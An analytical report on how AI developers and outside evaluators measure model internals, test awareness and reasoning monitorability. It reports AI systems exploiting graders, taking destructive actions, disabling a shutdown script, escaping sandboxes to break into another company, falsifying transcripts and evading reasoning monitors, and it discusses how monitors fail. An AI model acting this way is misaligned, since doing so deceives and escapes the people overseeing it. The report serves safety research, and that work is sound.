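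A sealed test can provide some evidence about the probe itself. The developer gives the analyst hashes of the probe, its cut-off and the model's weights. The analyst then writes new prompts, including tests in a conversational style and ordinary requests that look like exams, and keeps the labels secret. The developer runs the probe and returns a score for each prompt, and the analyst calculates the error rates. Since the developer does not know the labels, it cannot easily tune the probe to them or drop the prompts that the probe gets wrong.

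Even with a perfect result, the analyst could not tell whether the developer had produced the scores with a classifier that reads only the text. To rule this out, someone other than the developer has to run the saved probe on the model's activations, which requires access to the model.

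## What laboratories and evaluators do in practice

By late 2026, the system cards that AI companies publish with new models often contained evidence about what a model was "thinking" as it worked, taken from its activations or its written reasoning. Either source can be used to support a claim such as "the model suspected a test". However, a model can leave a thought out of its written reasoning, and a tool that reads activations can report a thought the model never had.

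### What Anthropic measures inside Claude

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview's internals to monitor its training. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the model's April 2026 system card, describes an automated pipeline that picked out sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The pipeline sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which a latent's activation reached the 99th percentile, grouped them, and filtered the groups for worrying behaviour.

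A percentile cut-off helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it cannot measure how common a problem is. If Anthropic sets the cut-off on the same transcripts it screens, each latent will flag about one in a hundred of them, whether the model deceives constantly or never. Evidence about deception comes from what reviewers find in the flagged transcripts.

The card also reports interventions. Anthropic derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who feel them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, adding the directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and adding those for negative emotions made them rarer, the opposite of what someone might well have guessed from the labels alone. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, adds that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations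 of being evaluated to see whether its behaviour changed.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. "Awareness" is a strong word for this evidence, since a model reading a crime novel would presumably also represent wrongdoing. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the June card, reports that in coding tasks where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6 percent showed the model exploiting the grader. These rates don't apply to training as a whole.

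Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes the model's activations more important as a source of evidence, although the finding itself is about performance.

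Anthropic reports these results separately, and its overall risk judgement can depend on other evidence. Its September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic had already discussed this change in its August risk report. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

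Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. The team changed direction because a complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

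Two other developments made this more urgent. Monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor is a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

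### Testing a tool that puts activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

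FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. But before the main training, the researchers trained both models on text summaries written by another Claude model, and this step alone typically produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. A fair baseline is therefore the score of a tool that has learned to summarise what the model is reading, not 0.

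Training never checks whether a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this separately on five tasks where they could predict what information an activation should contain. The descriptions recovered more of this information as training progressed, although on one task the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read the original text would do well on all five tasks, so these tests can compare NLAs but cannot show that reading activations adds anything to reading the text.

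They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. If the second model relied on odd word choices instead of meaning, rewording the description would ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing it, reordering its points and translating it into French all lowered FVE only slightly.

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and the rate did not fall with training. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Anthropic's researchers give more weight to repeated claims. But repetition is weaker support than it seems, because the same tool writes every description and neighbouring activations share much of their content, so errors can recur too. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether claims about the model's thoughts are equally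 reliable.

Interventions gave partial support. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. This is better evidence because the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

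### Measuring test awareness that the model does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect this belief and predicted which way the measurement would move. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50. The grader's labels matched those of two authors on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

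In the first comparison, the measured rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 4 percent among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using its coding tool. The researchers treat this as an approximate noise floor, but two transcripts out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 percent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, gives a rate below 1 percent for real conversations on Claude.ai. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports much higher rates on some evaluations, including 16 percent on one about destructive coding and 26 percent on a coding benchmark.

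Both flagged staff transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The measurement had apparently responded to the topic of testing rather than to a belief about being tested. A matched set of prompts that mention a past test can expose this error.

In the second comparison, the researchers added or subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the measured rate moved as predicted each time. Because they had derived the direction from prompts that announced a test, this shows that the NLA can detect that direction, but not that the direction represents the model's belief.

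The third comparison used more realistic versions of the prompts from eleven evaluations. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within noise. In the published example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a chatty message from someone in a laboratory, so a tool that responded only to layout would also have given a lower score. Rewriting ordinary requests as exam questions, as Devbunova did, would help show whether lower awareness or the changed layout explains the drop.

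The rule for counting a transcript as aware also affects the rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 descriptions in 4.9 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Sampling can also miss real awareness. If the model considers a test in only 50 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses that passage about 53 percent of the time. This may partly explain a surprising result on a blackmail evaluation, where the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it. But the descriptions also missed the awareness at tokens right beside the statement, so a larger sample might not solve the problem.

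Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions, not for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested. The developer in the running example could use it to choose the more convincing of two safety tests, but would need to calibrate the raw rate on known cases before comparing it with the 10 percent limit.

The same paper tests whether NLAs help an auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (the model that scores answers during training). The target had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases. Noqta reports success rates of 12 to 15 percent with an NLA and under 3 percent for the baselines.

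Three choices may have favoured the NLA, all of which the researchers disclose:

- They trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer did not mention reward models, and a real auditor would not know which layer to choose.
- They added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, then adjusted the rules until the grader matched their own marks on 22 reports. They froze the rules before grading all the runs, but agreement on those 22 reports is not an independent check.
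- They built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so it may have mentioned the fictional study from its own memory and not because the activation contained it.

The last point matters a great deal for claims about what the model was thinking at a particular moment, but hardly at all to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, since either source would reveal it. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often the NLA mentions the study when there is no hidden objective to find.

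### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues argue that researchers should measure progress towards a real goal with an objective task, which they call a proxy task. Success on the task should be enough to convince the researchers that they are closer to the goal.

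Disappointment with SAEs was a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not say what a lower error implied about how useful they were. It learned more from practical tasks, on which SAEs mostly disappointed. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Interpretability had helped make the tests useful again, but 8 percent may not be the true rate. It could be too low because the subtraction removed the awareness only partly, or too high because disturbing the activations might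 itself cause bad behaviour. Subtracting random directions of the same size would test the second possibility.

DeepMind's researchers also advise trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to measure its internals.

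Some commenters objected to the whole approach. One argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team concedes that curiosity-driven research may produce bigger breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The team says its own members disagree about the balance. The dispute is mainly about where to spend effort. Lindsey's team explores freely and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check.

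DeepMind's researchers warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they advise people to keep looking for such gaps. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the researchers never explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal, or who should check and when. A partial solution is to keep some cases labelled for what the proxy is meant to measure, and score them again whenever the model or the tool changes. This works for lies about known facts, but less well for test awareness, where the labels are also uncertain.

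*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the metric ends up replacing understanding, and that NLAs fail by both standards because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and descriptions can include thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points, but one of their cases shows that an NLA can still be useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later confirmed the hypothesis they had drawn from the NLA by finding faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

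### OpenAI's monitorability results come from written reasoning

OpenAI measures the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, using the model's written reasoning, not its activations. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, which defines monitorability as the extent to which this reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI reports results separately for ordinary conditions and for adversarial conditions, where it gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

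OpenAI's Astra model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that its monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. In one evaluation quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The trade publication Forkast reports that a score for how well the model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent.

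According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, so its greater ability to evade monitoring doesn't imply a greater tendency to misbehave.

Monitorability is also a proxy. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers proposed a way to measure it and found that monitors that could read the model's written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In one of their three types of test, the output alone should reveal whether the model misbehaved, and the researchers check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points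 out that judging the output often requires rules of thumb, which produce wrong labels.

Labelling errors can considerably distort a monitor's measured catch rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor catches 90 of them with no false alarms. If the labelling rule also wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 900 runs as misbehaviour, the monitor appears to miss 45 more cases, and its measured catch rate falls from 90 percent to 90/145, or 62 percent.

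The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company amended the alignment section six days after publication. It clarified which tests it had built after training and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### What outside evaluators can see

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the restricted environments of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it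 evaluated.

METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A reader of the report therefore has no evidence from the model's internals to check, although someone may have examined them. To allow this kind of examination after an incident, a developer needs to preserve the exact model and a way to rerun it.

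The table compares the main measurements by what they read and what an outsider could check.

| Measurement | What it reads | How the developer or evaluator reports it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE flags on Mythos Preview's training | Activations | Groups of flagged transcripts | Little without Anthropic's cooperation |
| NLA measure of test awareness in Opus 4.6 | Activations, through a language model | A rate for each evaluation, beside the rate at which the model mentions a test | The method on open models, but not the figures for Claude |
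| Monitorability of GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning | Separate results for ordinary and adversarial conditions | Little without the full written reasoning |
| Investigation of the July incident | Transcripts, including written reasoning | A written report | The report's reasoning, but not the model |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is cautious about every kind of monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. The last warning comes from *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with experts, so it is informed opinion about a trend rather than measured evidence of one.

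METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an evaluator's conclusions can depend on access. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

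Both companies have since given some evaluators closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers can judge a redaction more easily if the evaluator says whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

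Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes specific claims for evaluators to test, starting with three: that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. An evaluator could refute the first by finding one unmonitored use and test the second with staged incidents. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for outsiders to verify how much computation models can do in sequence without writing anything readable. Redwood thinks interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so developers would not have to reveal their designs.

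### Which checks are common

The most common check in these documents is to change something and see whether the measurement or the behaviour responds as expected. Anthropic does this with steering, edited descriptions and rewritten prompts. Its researchers also compare methods with each other. For instance, NLA descriptions agreed well with SAE latents, but latents usually represent broader concepts, so the comparison does little to test specific claims.

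Laboratories and research benchmarks also commonly report separate results instead of a single combined score. Anthropic reports measured awareness beside stated awareness, and OpenAI reports ordinary and adversarial conditions separately. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, has one track for finding the circuit behind a task and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable, since a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

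Research papers compare measurements with simple alternatives more clearly than the system cards do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Laboratories also release materials for their methods more often than for their results. Anthropic released code and trained NLAs for open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code in *Circuits Updates* for a simpler tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers. Outsiders can use these to test the methods, but not to confirm a figure reported for Claude.

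Thresholds that could refute a claim are much harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues predicted the direction of each change in measured awareness, but did not say how small a change would count as failure. None of the documents described here reports an outside evaluator recomputing a published measurement from the activations of a company's own model, although the new access agreements might make that possible.
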